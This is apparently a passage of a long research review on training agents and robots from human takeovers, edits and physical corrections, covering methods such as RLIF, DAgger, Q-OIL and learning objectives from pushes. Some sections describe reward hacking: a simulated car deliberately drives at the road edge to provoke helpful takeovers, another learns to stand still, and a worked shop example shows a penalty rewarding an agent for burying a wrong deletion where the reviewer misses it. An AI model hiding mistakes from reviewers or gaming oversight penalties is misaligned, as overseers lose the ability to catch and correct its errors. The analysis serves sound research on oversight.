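Here a is the program's action and h is the person's, each a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. If the program accelerates straight ahead while the person brakes, the penalty is at its maximum of 2. If both accelerate hard but steer slightly differently, the penalty is close to 0. The formula ignores the strength of the actions, so a program at full throttle gets no penalty if the person presses the same pedal gently.

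Training took about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, with the person in control for roughly 8,300 of them. Tested alone on new roads, the car reached its destination 83% of the time. The best ordinary reinforcement learning method had a success rate of 82% after a million training steps. There were about 2,770 safety violations during that training, compared with 30 when the person was present.

Li and colleagues also removed the takeover cost, and the car came to rely on the person, as expected from the shop example. It learned to drive straight at the edge of the road, because the person would then take over and drive well, which raised its value estimate. When tested alone, the car never reached its destination. They did only one run because human time was limited, but the training signal should produce this behaviour.

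*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses only the penalty as its training signal. The action just before an intervention gets −1 and every other action gets 0. The program gets no task reward, and the person's corrections don't have to be good. In the paper's example, a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a crash. Copying the driver would teach the car to brake at the last moment, whereas penalising the action before the intervention teaches it to avoid that situation.

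The simulation experiments varied the intervening expert's skill and when it stepped in. Usually it stepped in when a separate value estimate was clearly higher for its action than for the agent's. For comparison, it sometimes stepped in at random. The table also includes HG-DAgger, a method that copies the expert's corrections. A score of 100 matches a good reference policy. The first column gives the expert's own score.

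| Task and expert's score | RLIF | RLIF, random interventions | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand, about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walking, about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Two-legged walking, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |

An expert that could barely walk still trained an agent to walk well, because the expert could tell when the agent was going wrong. HG-DAgger beat RLIF in only one comparison (113 against 109), in which the best walking expert intervened at random. RLIF also worked on a real robot arm with a human overseer. In 20 minutes, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 millimetres of tolerance, succeeding every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

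Luo and colleagues back this up with a bound on how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one:

shortfall ≤ min(V\* − V_ref, V\* − V_exp) + δε / (1 − γ)

V\* is the value of the best policy, V_exp is the value of the expert's own behaviour, and V_ref is the value of the reference policy, which the expert uses to judge when to step in. The last term grows with δ, the size of mistake that the expert tolerates, and with ε, a measure of how often the agent's actions differ from those of the expert and the reference policy. For a copying method, V\* − V_exp replaces the minimum. An expert who judges better than they act is therefore more useful as a source of penalties than as a model to copy. The bound assumes that the expert usually steps in when the agent is clearly worse, and random interventions violate this assumption.

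### Whether the penalty teaches the agent to avoid edits

An agent can reduce a penalty for edits by avoiding edits as well as by acting better. For some algorithms, learning from executed actions provably removes the incentive to avoid them. When Li and colleagues replaced their graded penalty with a constant penalty of 1 for every takeover, the car learned to stay where it started and never moved in testing. They attribute this to late reactions. A person often takes over a moment after the mistake, when the program may already be correcting it, so a constant penalty punishes good actions as well as bad ones, and the car can avoid it by standing still. Their full method also produced a car that drove slowly and often gave way at junctions, but they attribute this caution to the people, who tended to rescue the car by braking.

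Disguise is a greater worry with software agents. Suppose the shop's reward is carelessly designed and gives +6 for any deletion that runs, and the agent could bury the wrong date in a long script where the reviewer overlooks it. Under plain credit, the open mistake and the hidden one both earn +6, so the agent gains nothing by hiding it. A penalty of 1 lowers the open mistake to +5, while hiding the mistake still earns +6, the same as fixing it, so the penalty creates an incentive to hide it. If the reward includes the lost orders, the hidden deletion earns −10 and the incentive disappears, but an overseer is most useful where the reward leaves something out.

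One reply is that an agent cannot disguise an unsafe action from a filter that computes safety, like the one in the drone experiments. Another is that inaction can be discouraged, either by a task reward or by an overseer who steps in when the agent stalls. The simulated experts in RLIF do step in, in principle, because they react to any action that is clearly worse than their own. A graded penalty also helps, as it did with the car, because a small correction is then penalized less than a serious one.

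In more recent work on robot arms, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds a second learning program that decides when the robot should act alone and when an automatic routine should assist it. This program is penalized each time it calls for assistance. The robot's own policy keeps its ordinary task reward and learns from the assisted steps too, so it has no penalty to avoid. Because the automatic assistance can hide how well the robot performs alone, the system regularly withdraws it for a while to measure progress, and lengthens these periods as the robot succeeds in them.

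Across five real tasks, including plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel, this system succeeded 89.67% of the time, with a person in control for 0.77% of the time. HIL-SERL, an earlier system that relies on a human operator, succeeded 83.67% of the time, with a person in control for 54.03%. The 0.77% figure leaves out the automatic help, so it measures saved human effort more than independence. The unassisted tests are the most useful part for the shop, which could run its agent on a copy of the database with no reviewer and count the wrong dates. This would show whether the agent relies on the reviewer, whichever training rule is used.

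None of these replies settles whether the proposed action should carry the credit or the penalty when a human reviewer reads an agent's commands, because a language model has far more opportunity to disguise a bad action than the robots and cars, which had little.

### When the agent corrects itself

Two papers from October 2026 divide training credit between a language model's first attempt and the correction. In both, the agent corrects its own attempt, so the papers are only indirectly relevant to edits by an overseer.

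In *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, Tian, Tang and Wu (2026) trained a model to write a program that redraws a given picture. The model writes a first version, sees the drawing or error it produces, and then writes a second. If the two versions score S0 and S1, the first attempt gets the full final score, S1, while the correction gets credit only for its improvement, S1 − S0.

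The choice between S1 and S1 − S0 matters because the training method compares several attempts at the same picture and reinforces those above the group's average. Suppose one correction leaves a score of 0.8 unchanged and another raises a score from 0.2 to 0.5. The first gets more credit under S1, even though it did nothing, while the second gets more under S1 − S0. When Tian and colleagues recalculated the credit for 8,000 recorded attempts, switching from S1 − S0 to S1 changed whether training encouraged or discouraged 37.2% of the corrections.

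They then trained the model with each combination of rules.

| Credit for the first attempt | Credit for the correction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | S1 − S0 | Training stayed stable and the model learned to correct its drawings |
| S0 | S1 − S0 | Training stayed stable but the corrections barely helped |
| S1 | S1 | Training collapsed from step 26 |
| S0 | S1 | Training collapsed from step 26 |

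In the collapsed runs, the corrections grew so long that most never finished, every score fell to zero and the model had nothing to learn from. With the first combination, 92.70% of the model's first attempts ran successfully, against 88.25% after the same amount of additional ordinary training. Tian and colleagues tested one model on one kind of task, and they don't claim that S1 would fail everywhere as credit for corrections.

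Plain credit improved the first attempts instead of making the model careless, probably because the model's corrections were modest. On average they raised the similarity score only from 0.538 to 0.545, so a better first attempt still led to a better final result. Plain credit is most misleading when the overseer is very good. The shop's reviewer turns every wide deletion into a perfect one, so a better first attempt no longer leads to a better result. With S0 = −10 and S1 = 6, the same rule would give the agent +6 for the wrong date and give the reviewer's correction +16.

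*Of Errors and Echoes* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk that an agent might profit from its own mistakes. Its method, ECHO, uses a separate language model to judge individual steps of a task. In the paper's example, a customer asks for a particular item and the agent selects the wrong one, which is a new error. Checking the wrong item's stock carries the error forward but adds no penalty. If the agent carries on after the mismatch becomes visible, that step is a missed correction and shares the penalty for the wrong item with the original error. If the agent goes back to the right item, that step is a successful correction and earns credit.

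ECHO caps the credit an agent gets for repairing its own error at a fixed fraction of the penalty for that error. Suppose the penalty is 0.4 and the repair would earn 0.5. Without a cap, the agent gains 0.1 by making a mistake and fixing it. If the cap is half the penalty, the repair earns 0.2 and the agent ends up 0.2 worse off than if it had made no mistake. The cap doesn't apply to faults that verifiably came from outside, such as a failing tool, since the agent can't gain credit by causing those.

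Models trained with ECHO scored highest on five of six tool-use benchmarks at both model sizes tested. On one benchmark, the larger model scored 9.51 points higher than it did with a reward for the final result alone. But of the four components that Diao and colleagues removed in turn, the cap contributed least, and judging each step by what the agent could see at the time contributed most. Agents may rarely make mistakes in order to fix them in these tasks, or the other components may already discourage this.

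In the shop, a person makes the repair, so the agent earns no repair credit to cap. The wrong date would incur a penalty as a new error. But the final reward of +6 would still apply to everything the agent wrote, so whether the agent learned to ask when unsure would again depend on the size of the penalty.

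## The view that an edit is a demonstration to copy

When the shop's reviewer changes 2025 to 2024, the edit shows both that the agent's command was wrong and what the right command was. A penalty uses only the first fact. A third view of training uses both by treating the edited action as a demonstration, an example of good behaviour for the agent to copy. The learning record then pairs the owner's request with the corrected command and needs no reward. Training makes that command more likely next time.

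Copying can train the agent quickly. Suppose the agent again starts with 70% wide deletions, 20% correct ones and 10% questions, and the reviewer's edits turn these into 90% correct deletions and 10% questions. A standard copying step changes each action's score by the difference between its share of the edited examples and its share of the agent's own proposals. With a step size of 1, one step raises correct deletions from 20% to 47% and improves the average reward without a reviewer from −5.60 to −1.01. Plain credit lowered correct deletions to 18%, and a penalty of 1 raised them only to 23%. A larger penalty would narrow the gap with copying, but it could only push the agent away from the wrong date, and the agent would have to find the right one by trial.

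Copying goes wrong when the reviewer knows something that the agent cannot know. With the ambiguous request from the earlier example, an agent without a reviewer should ask the owner for the date. But the reviewer already knows the date, so the edits only show commands with the right date in them, and an agent that copies them learns to guess instead of asking.

### Learning from the agent's own mistakes

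The case for copying corrections comes from imitation learning, which trains a policy on recorded demonstrations. A competent person rarely makes mistakes while demonstrating, so the policy gets few examples of how to recover from one. A small error by the policy then leads to a situation the data do not cover, where further errors are more likely.

Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and never recovers. It spends about 0.5 steps off course on average in a 10-step task, and about 37 in a 100-step task. If it recovered immediately, the averages would be 0.1 steps and 1 step. Without recovery, the number of steps off course initially grows with the square of the task's length.

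DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, collects the missing examples in four steps:

1. Train a policy on an expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the policy and return to step 2.

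*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) reports that this kind of feedback makes the error grow linearly with the task's length instead of quadratically. But the expert only labels the actions and does not control the robot. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can be dangerous on a real machine.

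The human-gated version, HG-DAgger, followed in 2019. The expert watches the robot, takes over when they see trouble, steers it back to a good situation and returns control. The policy then trains on the expert's steps as well as the original demonstrations. This is safer, but someone has to watch each robot all the time.

Current systems often combine takeovers with reinforcement learning. HIL-SERL, the system in which a person controlled the robot 54% of the time, stores each human step twice, as Lin and colleagues describe. One copy goes with the robot's ordinary experience and the other with the demonstrations, and each training batch draws on both. Training therefore uses the corrections more often than their share of the experience would suggest, but the task reward still determines how valuable they are. Human control ranged from 39% of the time for moving a ring to 77% for folding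 a towel.

### Which steps earn the success

When training uses a reward, someone has to decide which steps earned it. Suppose a two-armed robot has to open a flat paper bag, stand it up and put a bottle in it. The robot makes a mistake early on, a person corrects it, and the robot finishes the job. The episode earns a reward of 1.

| Steps | In control | What happens | Label if every step gets the outcome | Label if only the steps after the last correction get it |
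|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Robot | Opens the bag | 1 | None |
| 4 | Robot | Knocks the bag over | 1 | None |
| 5–7 | Person | Stands the bag up | 1 | None, but the robot copies these steps |
| 8–10 | Robot | Puts the bottle in | 1 | 1 |

If every step is labelled with the outcome, the robot is rewarded for knocking the bag over. Discounting doesn't help. With a discount factor of 0.9, the mistake at step 4 gets a reward of 0.53, while the good first step gets only 0.39 because it came earlier. And if the robot drops the bottle at step 10, the person's correction is blamed for that later failure.

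The last column follows the rule that Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*. If nobody intervenes, every step gets the outcome label. Otherwise, only the robot's steps after the last intervention get it, because the robot alone controlled what happened from then on.

The labels train an estimate of p, the probability that the robot will succeed from its current situation. A separate estimate predicts how many steps remain. The robot then copies its own successful steps, giving each one a weight between 0 and 2:

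weight = 1 + tanh((1 − p) · A_v + p · A_e)

A_v is the change in the estimated chance of success, measured in log-odds. A_e is 0 if the step brings the finish one step closer, as expected, and negative if it makes less progress. If p is 0.2 and a step raises the log-odds by 1 and brings the finish one step closer, its weight is 1.66. If p is 0.9 and a step leaves the chance of success unchanged but puts the finish one step further away, A_e is −2 and the weight is 0.05. Training therefore gives more weight to steps that improve an attempt that was likely to fail, and very little to steps that waste time in one that is likely to succeed. The person's steps initially have a weight of 1.

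Fang and colleagues tested this on three real tasks, with 50 trials per result.

| Training | Pencil pouch | Paper bag | Snack bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 36% | 44% | 12% |
| The new method, with the same extra training as its rivals | 60% | 78% | 22% |
| The new method, after further rounds of training | 92% | 88% | 38% |

The new method did better than the other methods on all three tasks with equal training. One of those other methods copied an equal mix of demonstrations and corrections, and it did worse on the pencil pouch and snack bag tasks than copying demonstrations alone.

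These results are weak evidence about the credit rule, because every version of the new method used it and the rivals without it also differed in other ways. In about half of the episodes that were going to fail, the operator took over and completed the task. These episodes have no robot steps after the last intervention, so they supply no outcome label under the rule. Much of the rule's effect may have come from excluding them. The rule also assigns no blame for the knocked-over bag, whereas treating the intervention as a negative reward would at least discourage knocking it over.

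### When people take over and how well they do it

Copying an edit means assuming that people step in at sensible moments and know what to do next. Teegavarapu and colleagues tested both assumptions with eight people who had steered robots remotely before. Each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three manipulation tasks with HIL-SERL's method. They watched two camera views and took over with a 3D mouse when they judged it was failing or making too little progress. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded steps. People controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps.

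To score these steps, the researchers trained a strong reference policy for each task and estimated how valuable each situation and action was.

People seemed to react to poor progress over several steps rather than to single bad actions. Just before a takeover, progress had stalled or reversed, but the robot's action was about as good, compared with the best available action, as at other times. The researchers turned this into a simple rule that predicts a takeover when the value of the situation has changed by less than some threshold over the last few steps. The best fit looked back nine steps and had a negative threshold, so the rule predicts takeovers after setbacks more than after pauses.

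| Basis for predicting a takeover | Predictions that were right | Takeover steps predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |
| The robot's current action is poor | 11% | 45% |
| Progress has stalled | 18% | 61% |

Stalled progress was the best predictor of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions were still wrong, so the three predictors only partly explain when people intervene. Penalising the action just before an intervention is also harder to justify if people respond to a run of poor steps, because the last step may not have caused the trouble.

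The corrections were often poor. The researchers divided the time the task would take after each human action by the time it would take after the best action. This ratio averaged 3.16 for corrections and 1.91 for demonstrations that people gave from the start. In 83% of takeovers, the robot advanced more slowly than the reference policy would have, and in 30% it lost progress. Still, the person's action was better than the robot's own in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant.

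People also tended to solve the task differently from the robot. Where people had intervened, the fully trained robot chose other actions, which scored higher. But people and robots succeeded about equally often, 70% to 80% of the time. The researchers conclude that people and robots had settled on different strategies, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. A robot gets conflicting training if it copies grasps from the left while its own experience favours grasps from the right.

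Eight experienced operators in a simulator are a narrow sample, and the 3D mouse may have made people clumsier than they would be guiding a real arm by hand. The scores also depend on learned value estimates, which may be unreliable for strategies that the reference policy rarely tried. But the main findings held for every participant and every task.

### A bonus that stays with the correction

Q-OIL, the training method that Teegavarapu and colleagues built on these findings, uses corrections to suggest where the robot should explore. It adds a small bonus to the task reward for each human step, which makes the robot more likely to try something similar. If the robot finds a better way, the task reward can outweigh the bonus.

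An ordinary critic would spread this bonus to the wrong steps, because its value for each step includes the rewards that follow. In the paper bag episode, suppose the bonus is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9. At step 5, the bonuses for the person's three steps are worth 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 = 0.271. Knocking the bag over at step 4 leads to those bonuses, so its value rises by 0.9 × 0.271, or about 0.24. The robot would learn to knock bags over, much as the simulated car without a penalty for takeovers learned to drive at the edge of the road.

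The remedy is to train two critics:

Q_task(s, a) ← r + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

Q_opt(s, a) ← r + bonus + γ · Q_task(s′, a′)

The task critic, Q_task, never includes the bonus. The optimistic critic, Q_opt, adds the bonus for the current step but uses the task critic's value for the next step. In the example, the bonus adds 0.1 to each of the person's steps and nothing to the mistake. The policy learns from Q_opt and is also weakly trained to copy the person. Bonuses become less frequent as the person takes over less often.

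In both formulas, a′ is an action the robot's own policy would choose next, as in Virtual Sarsa. The value the task critic assigns to knocking the bag over therefore depends on how well the robot would cope afterwards on its own. In this respect, Q-OIL is consistent with the view that learning should use the executed action, but it also favours actions a person executed.

With two separate critics, performance stayed stable as the bonus rose from 0.01 to 0.5, but without that separation it fell as the bonus grew.

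They then had four people train robots with six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs in total. Q-OIL had the highest success rates and needed the fewest interventions. HG-DAgger made some progress, but HIL-SERL and RLIF, which penalises the action before an intervention, failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. RLIF had done well with simulated experts, and the difference between when they intervened and when people did may partly explain why.

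On three tasks with a real robot arm and one supervisor, Q-OIL had success rates 10 to 50 percentage points higher than the competing methods and required almost 30% less human effort. The researchers also used it to improve a pretrained policy for a two-armed robot, and compared it with a method that copies corrections alongside reinforcement learning.

| Task | Copying plus reinforcement learning | Q-OIL |
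|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 0% success, human in control for 25% of training | 50% success, human in control for 18% |
| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | 30% success, human in control for 24% | 70% success, human in control for 11% |

The coffee results come from only ten trials per method, so the exact gap there is uncertain.

A further simulation varied the quality of the corrections. HG-DAgger was competitive when the supervisor was perfect, and Q-OIL's advantage was largest with the weakest supervisors. Copying is therefore reasonable when the correction is easy to get right, such as when a reviewer fixes a date.

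### Taking over before the mistake

People may step in late because they cannot see what the robot is about to do. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave the operator a headset that draws the robot's next 1.5 seconds of planned movement in the air, so the operator can take over before a bad plan runs. During the takeover, the robot still makes a new plan every half second and the headset shows it, so the operator can hand back control once a plan looks good.

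This gives the training program two movements from the same starting point: the plan the operator rejected, A⁻, and the movement that ran instead, A⁺. Together they form a preference pair, two versions of an action with one marked as better. Training minimises

−log σ(β · (ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)))

where ℓ is the policy's error in reproducing a movement, β sets how sharply the two errors are compared, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The policy improves on this measure by making A⁺ easier for itself to produce than A⁻.

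The researchers tested each of the two training methods with early takeovers, late takeovers and a mix (two early episodes and three late ones). The table shows average success rates over four real tasks, with 25 trials on each.

| Training method | Late takeovers | Early takeovers | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the correction (HG-DAgger) | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| Preferring the correction to the rejected plan | 31% | 54% | 12% |

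Earlier takeovers barely improved copying but helped a great deal when the training also used the rejected plans. However, copying the mix did almost as well as the best combination, and the same mix ruined the preference method. In the paper's main comparison, average success rises from 44% to 70% across all amounts of demonstration data, but both the timing and the training method change, so neither explains the whole gain.

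Timing had a clearer effect on the robots' habits. Robots trained on late takeovers made about ten times as many unnecessary recovery movements, such as backing away when nothing had gone wrong, because they had learned the recovery along with the task.

### Edits to part of a movement

The studies so far all use takeovers. Xu and colleagues made the most direct comparison with partial edits. Their spring-like controller lets a person push a robot's hand while its program keeps running. They used the same equipment to collect 50 correction episodes by pushing and 50 by takeover, and trained the same kind of policy on each set. The tasks were standing up books on a shelf and fitting a belt around two pulleys.

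| Task | Before corrections | Trained on takeovers | Trained on pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing up books | 40% | 55% | 100% |
| Fitting a belt | 20% | 40% | 70% |

Each result comes from 20 trials, so some of the gap on the belt task, 14 successes against 8, could be luck. The robots trained on takeovers sometimes made large, erratic movements, such as pulling their fingers back too early. The researchers attribute these to the abrupt switch of control, which put movements into the data that the person had not intended.

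They also trained a small second network on the edits, rather than the original policy. It learned the difference between the program's command and the corrected one, and added that difference to later commands. When they trained the original policy further on the corrections alone, its success rate fell by an average of 30 percentage points on the books and 15 on the belt. The second network also needed examples of when to do nothing, so they included stretches without corrections and labelled them as zero change. For the shop, this suggests keeping the commands that the reviewer approved without edits as well as the edited ones.

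Huang and colleagues build a partial edit after a person takes over from the robot. When the contact forces differ too much from the policy's prediction, the robot stops and a person demonstrates the rest of an insertion by hand. A program then bends the last stretch of the robot's original path to lead smoothly into the demonstration, changing it as little as possible. A second network learns the differences. Huang and colleagues report an average success rate more than 37% higher than the alternatives, which included plain copying and further training of the original policy.

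Some findings about takeovers apply to edits better than others. The problem of dividing credit applies in full, because a success that follows an edit is partly due to the edit. But the rule that labels only the steps after the last intervention assumes that either the robot or the person controls each step. The robot and the person both control an edited step, and if the person keeps intervening until the end, no steps are left to label.

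Edits probably suffer less than takeovers from poor quality. In a takeover, a person steers an unfamiliar machine for many steps, whereas an edit leaves most of the action unchanged. A right-handed grasp also stays right-handed when someone nudges it, so strategies are less likely to conflict. This is a guess, because none of these studies scored partial edits the way Teegavarapu and colleagues scored takeovers. Late timing should affect anyone who pushes a moving robot, but not the shop's reviewer, who sees each command before it runs. That reviewer is in some ways closer to the expert in the original DAgger, who names the right action for a situation the agent has reached, except that the agent also carries out the reviewer's action.

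### Correcting one step of an argument

*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, offers a closer parallel to the reviewer's edit. In it, a four-billion-parameter language model corrects its own failed solutions. The model compares its solution with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a single replacement. It then continues from the replacement as if it had written that step originally.

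The researchers tried this on 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row. The model got the right answer in 1.56% of attempts when it continued from the replacement, compared with 0.07% when it continued from its original wrong step. It solved 80 of the problems at least once, up from 29.

They then trained the model to copy the corrections, and compared several choices of what to copy on 235 problems.

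| What the model copies | Problems solved at least once | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Its own steps before the mistake and the replacement | 202 | 7.71% |
| The same, including replacements that never led to a right answer | 196 | 5.06% |
| The replacement without the earlier steps | 162 | 2.87% |
| The earlier steps, the replacement and everything after it | 111 | 2.31% |

The steps before the mistake matter because a correction only makes sense after the text it corrects. Leaving out the later steps helped, and the researchers suggest that copying them would make the model less likely to explore other ways to finish during the reinforcement learning that follows.

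This seems to contradict the credit rule from the robot study, which leaves the steps before an intervention unlabelled and rewards the ones after it. The rules differ because a takeover locates the mistake less precisely than a reference solution does. A takeover shows only that something went wrong earlier, so any of the robot's previous steps could be at fault. With the reference solution, the model can find the first wrong step, so the steps before it are probably sound. An edit to a command also shows where the mistake is. When the reviewer changes only the date, they have in effect approved the rest, so the agent can safely copy the whole edited command.

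Corrections of this kind also stay close to what the model would write anyway. A replacement step was usually under 200 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), whereas a full solution averaged nearly 7,000. After the copying stage, the researchers used ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the results on four sets of competition problems that the model had not trained on. The scores below are averages over the four sets.

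| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32.0 |
| Copying whole reference solutions, then reinforcement learning | 21.2 |
| Copying single corrected steps, then reinforcement learning | 34.9 |

Copying whole solutions left the model worse than it started, while copying single corrections added about 3 points to what reinforcement learning achieved alone. The paper highlights a gain of nearly 14 points on one of the four sets, but reinforcement learning alone accounts for almost 12 of those points.

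The model needed a reference solution to correct itself well. Without one, its replacements led to a right answer in only 0.17% of attempts. Yang and colleagues therefore show how to learn from a good correction more than how to get one. In the shop, the reviewer provides the knowledge that the model got from the reference solution.

### Adding the reason for a correction

A copied correction may not help when the scene changes. If a person steers a robot's hand around a coffee machine, the recorded movement fits that machine in that position. The same movement could hit something in another kitchen.

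In *OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026), the person is asked to say what the correction was for, such as avoiding the machine's steam handle. A model that understands images and text then writes a short program with two main parts. A condition specifies when the advice applies, for instance when the mug is near the machine, and a penalty measures how badly a movement violates the advice. The system uses the recording to check that the penalty is higher just before the takeover than during the correction. If it isn't, the model revises the program.

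The robot's policy stays unchanged. When the condition applies and the cost gets too high, the policy proposes several movements, the system predicts where each would lead, and the robot carries out the one with the lowest cost. This method goes beyond copying because the program infers a goal from the correction, but it uses the same takeovers as HG-DAgger, so the two can be compared directly.

In simulated kitchens, people gave the robot five to eight corrections per task, and training it further on them improved its success by 40% in the same scenes. The improvement did not carry over to new object positions or new kitchens, whereas OopsieRecover worked in both. On real robots, OopsieRecover completed an average of 61% of the stages of a task, compared with 35% for the next-best method. In one test, the researchers wrote a program from a single correction about the steam handle, then steered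 the robot towards the handle in ten new scenes. The program detected the danger and prevented the collision every time.

On a task with a coffee mug, OopsieRecover succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections, compared with 28% for HG-DAgger. The paper is inconsistent about how many corrections HG-DAgger had received by then, giving eight in one place and three times as many in another. OopsieRecover had an advantage in these simulations because it could use the simulator's own physics to predict each movement. The method handles only advice about positions and shapes, so it could not learn to grip an egg more gently.

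The shop's edits likewise give the correction but not the reason for it. An agent that copies the corrected date could learn either to use the year in the request or to always write 2024. Both rules fit the data until the owner asks for a different year. If the reviewer added the note "use the year the owner gave," that would rule out the wrong one.

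## The view that an edit is evidence of what the overseer wants

Suppose a person changes the speed that a delivery vehicle's program proposed, and the vehicle drives at 30 km/h. The person wanted it to slow down if the program had proposed 50 km/h, or to speed up if it had proposed 10. The executed action is the same in both cases, so only the difference between a and a′ shows what the person cared enough to change. On a fourth view of training, the agent should therefore learn from that difference.

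On this view, the agent uses the edit to estimate the overseer's objective, meaning how much the overseer cares about each aspect of the task, and then chooses actions to suit it. This is attractive mainly because an objective carries over to new situations, where a copied movement may not help. A robot that infers "keep the mug low" from a push over one table will also stay low over the next one. In the shop, the change from 2025 to 2024 suggests that the owner wants to keep the 2024 orders, which also matters when the agent tidies up invoices or customer records.

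### Learning from a push

Most robot arms treat a push as a disturbance. They give way while the person pushes and then return to the planned path, so the person has to push again. Bajcsy, Losey and their co-authors argued in 2017 that people usually push a robot on purpose, because its objective is wrong. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) sets out the full method for learning the objective from such pushes.

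The robot scores a path on several features, such as how close a mug stays to the table and how upright it is. Each feature has a weight, and the path's total score is

R(path) = θ · Φ(path)

where Φ is the list of feature scores and θ is the list of weights. The robot plans the path with the highest total under its current weights. When someone pushes it, it does three things:

1. It bends the planned path in the direction of the push. Neighbouring points move along with the one the person pushed, while the start and end stay fixed. The bent path stands for the path the person wanted.
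2. It compares the features of the two paths and shifts the weights by the difference: θ_new = θ + η · (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)), where η is a step size.
3. It plans a new path with the new weights and carries on.

Suppose the robot already gives weight to keeping the mug upright but none to its height. A person pushes the arm down and accidentally tilts the mug slightly. With a step size of 0.5, the weights change as follows.

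| Feature | Planned path | Bent path | Difference | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug close to the table | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mug upright | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The robot will now carry the mug lower, as the person wanted, but it also gives slightly less weight to keeping the mug upright to avoid spilling coffee. To limit such unintended changes, Losey and colleagues propose updating only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the example, the weight for height still rises to 0.2 and the weight for keeping the mug upright stays at 0.5.

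The formula follows from an assumption about people, which is that they are more likely to make corrections that score higher on their own objective and take less effort:

P(bent path | θ) ∝ exp( R(bent path) − λ · ‖bent path − planned path‖² )

The last term measures how far the person moved the path, and λ sets how much they mind the effort. If two corrections take equal effort and one scores a point higher, the person is about 2.7 times as likely to make the higher-scoring one. The update in step 2 comes, after some simplification, from finding the weights that best explain the push while keeping them close to their old values.

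This assumption is easier for people to meet than the one behind copying, because the correction only has to improve on the robot's plan. Corrections can still fail to do that, as they often did in the takeover study by Teegavarapu and colleagues.

Losey and colleagues tested the rule in simulation and with people. One simulated person tended to pull the mug towards themselves while pushing it down. This simulated person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one at a time.

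Ten people then corrected a real robot arm that carried a cup at a bad angle, too high, or over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned from their corrections than when it returned to its original plan. On a seven-point scale for how well the robot understood what they wanted, they rated it 5.1 on average when it learned and 1.7 when it did not, though they did not find it more predictable when it learned. The researchers had shown them the path to aim for, so the study tests whether a robot can recover a known objective, which is easier than discovering what someone privately wants.

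In a second study, 12 people compared the two update rules. When the robot had both the height and the angle of the cup wrong, changing one weight at a time brought it closer to the right objective. When only the height was wrong, the same rule better preserved the correct angle, but the robot learned the height less accurately.

A push can also mislead because people cannot fix everything at once. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet patch on a table. A person pushes one arm away from the patch, but this brings the arms together and squeezes the bag, so the person then has to adjust the other arm. A robot that learns from the first push alone will mistakenly learn that the person wants to squeeze the bag. The paper's method looks for an objective that explains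 the whole sequence of pushes. In tests with people, it inferred their objectives better than methods that treated each push separately or considered only the final path.

### What the timing of a correction adds

The update formula uses where a person moved the robot but not when they stepped in. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) tested whether the timing also helps a robot infer the goal.

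They used recordings of 120 people, each of whom supervised a robot arm during 64 attempts to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour. Some of the robot's planned paths led to the wrong hole or slightly off target. Participants could grab the arm and guide it at any time. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it was following fixed plans. The recordings cover 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections, counting only the first correction in each attempt.

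A neural network learned to predict when people would step in, using seven measures of the robot's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the goal. For each new correction, the program takes possible goals on a grid with one-centimetre spacing and estimates how likely a person with each goal would have been to step in at that moment.

Suppose the shape belongs in either a red hole or a blue one. People step in at this moment 30% of the time if it belongs in the red hole and 5% of the time if it belongs in the blue one. If both holes were equally likely beforehand, the timing makes the probability of red 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or 86%. If the direction of the push also favours red by 60 to 40, multiplying the two pieces of evidence raises this to 90%. The study gave timing more weight than position because that worked best in trial runs.

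| Position information used | Corrections included | Effect of adding timing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the person grabbed the arm and first moved it | Those in the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the path | More accurate than position or timing alone |
| The same | All, including the latest | Less accurate than position alone |
| Where the person let go | Any of these sets | No more accurate than position alone |

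Timing helps a robot guess early what a person is about to do. Once the correction is over, timing adds nothing, because people usually let go very close to the goal. Training normally happens after the correction, so timing may be more useful for helping the person during the correction than for learning. Wang and colleagues suggest that timing could still help with learning in tasks where the end of a correction reveals less about the goal.

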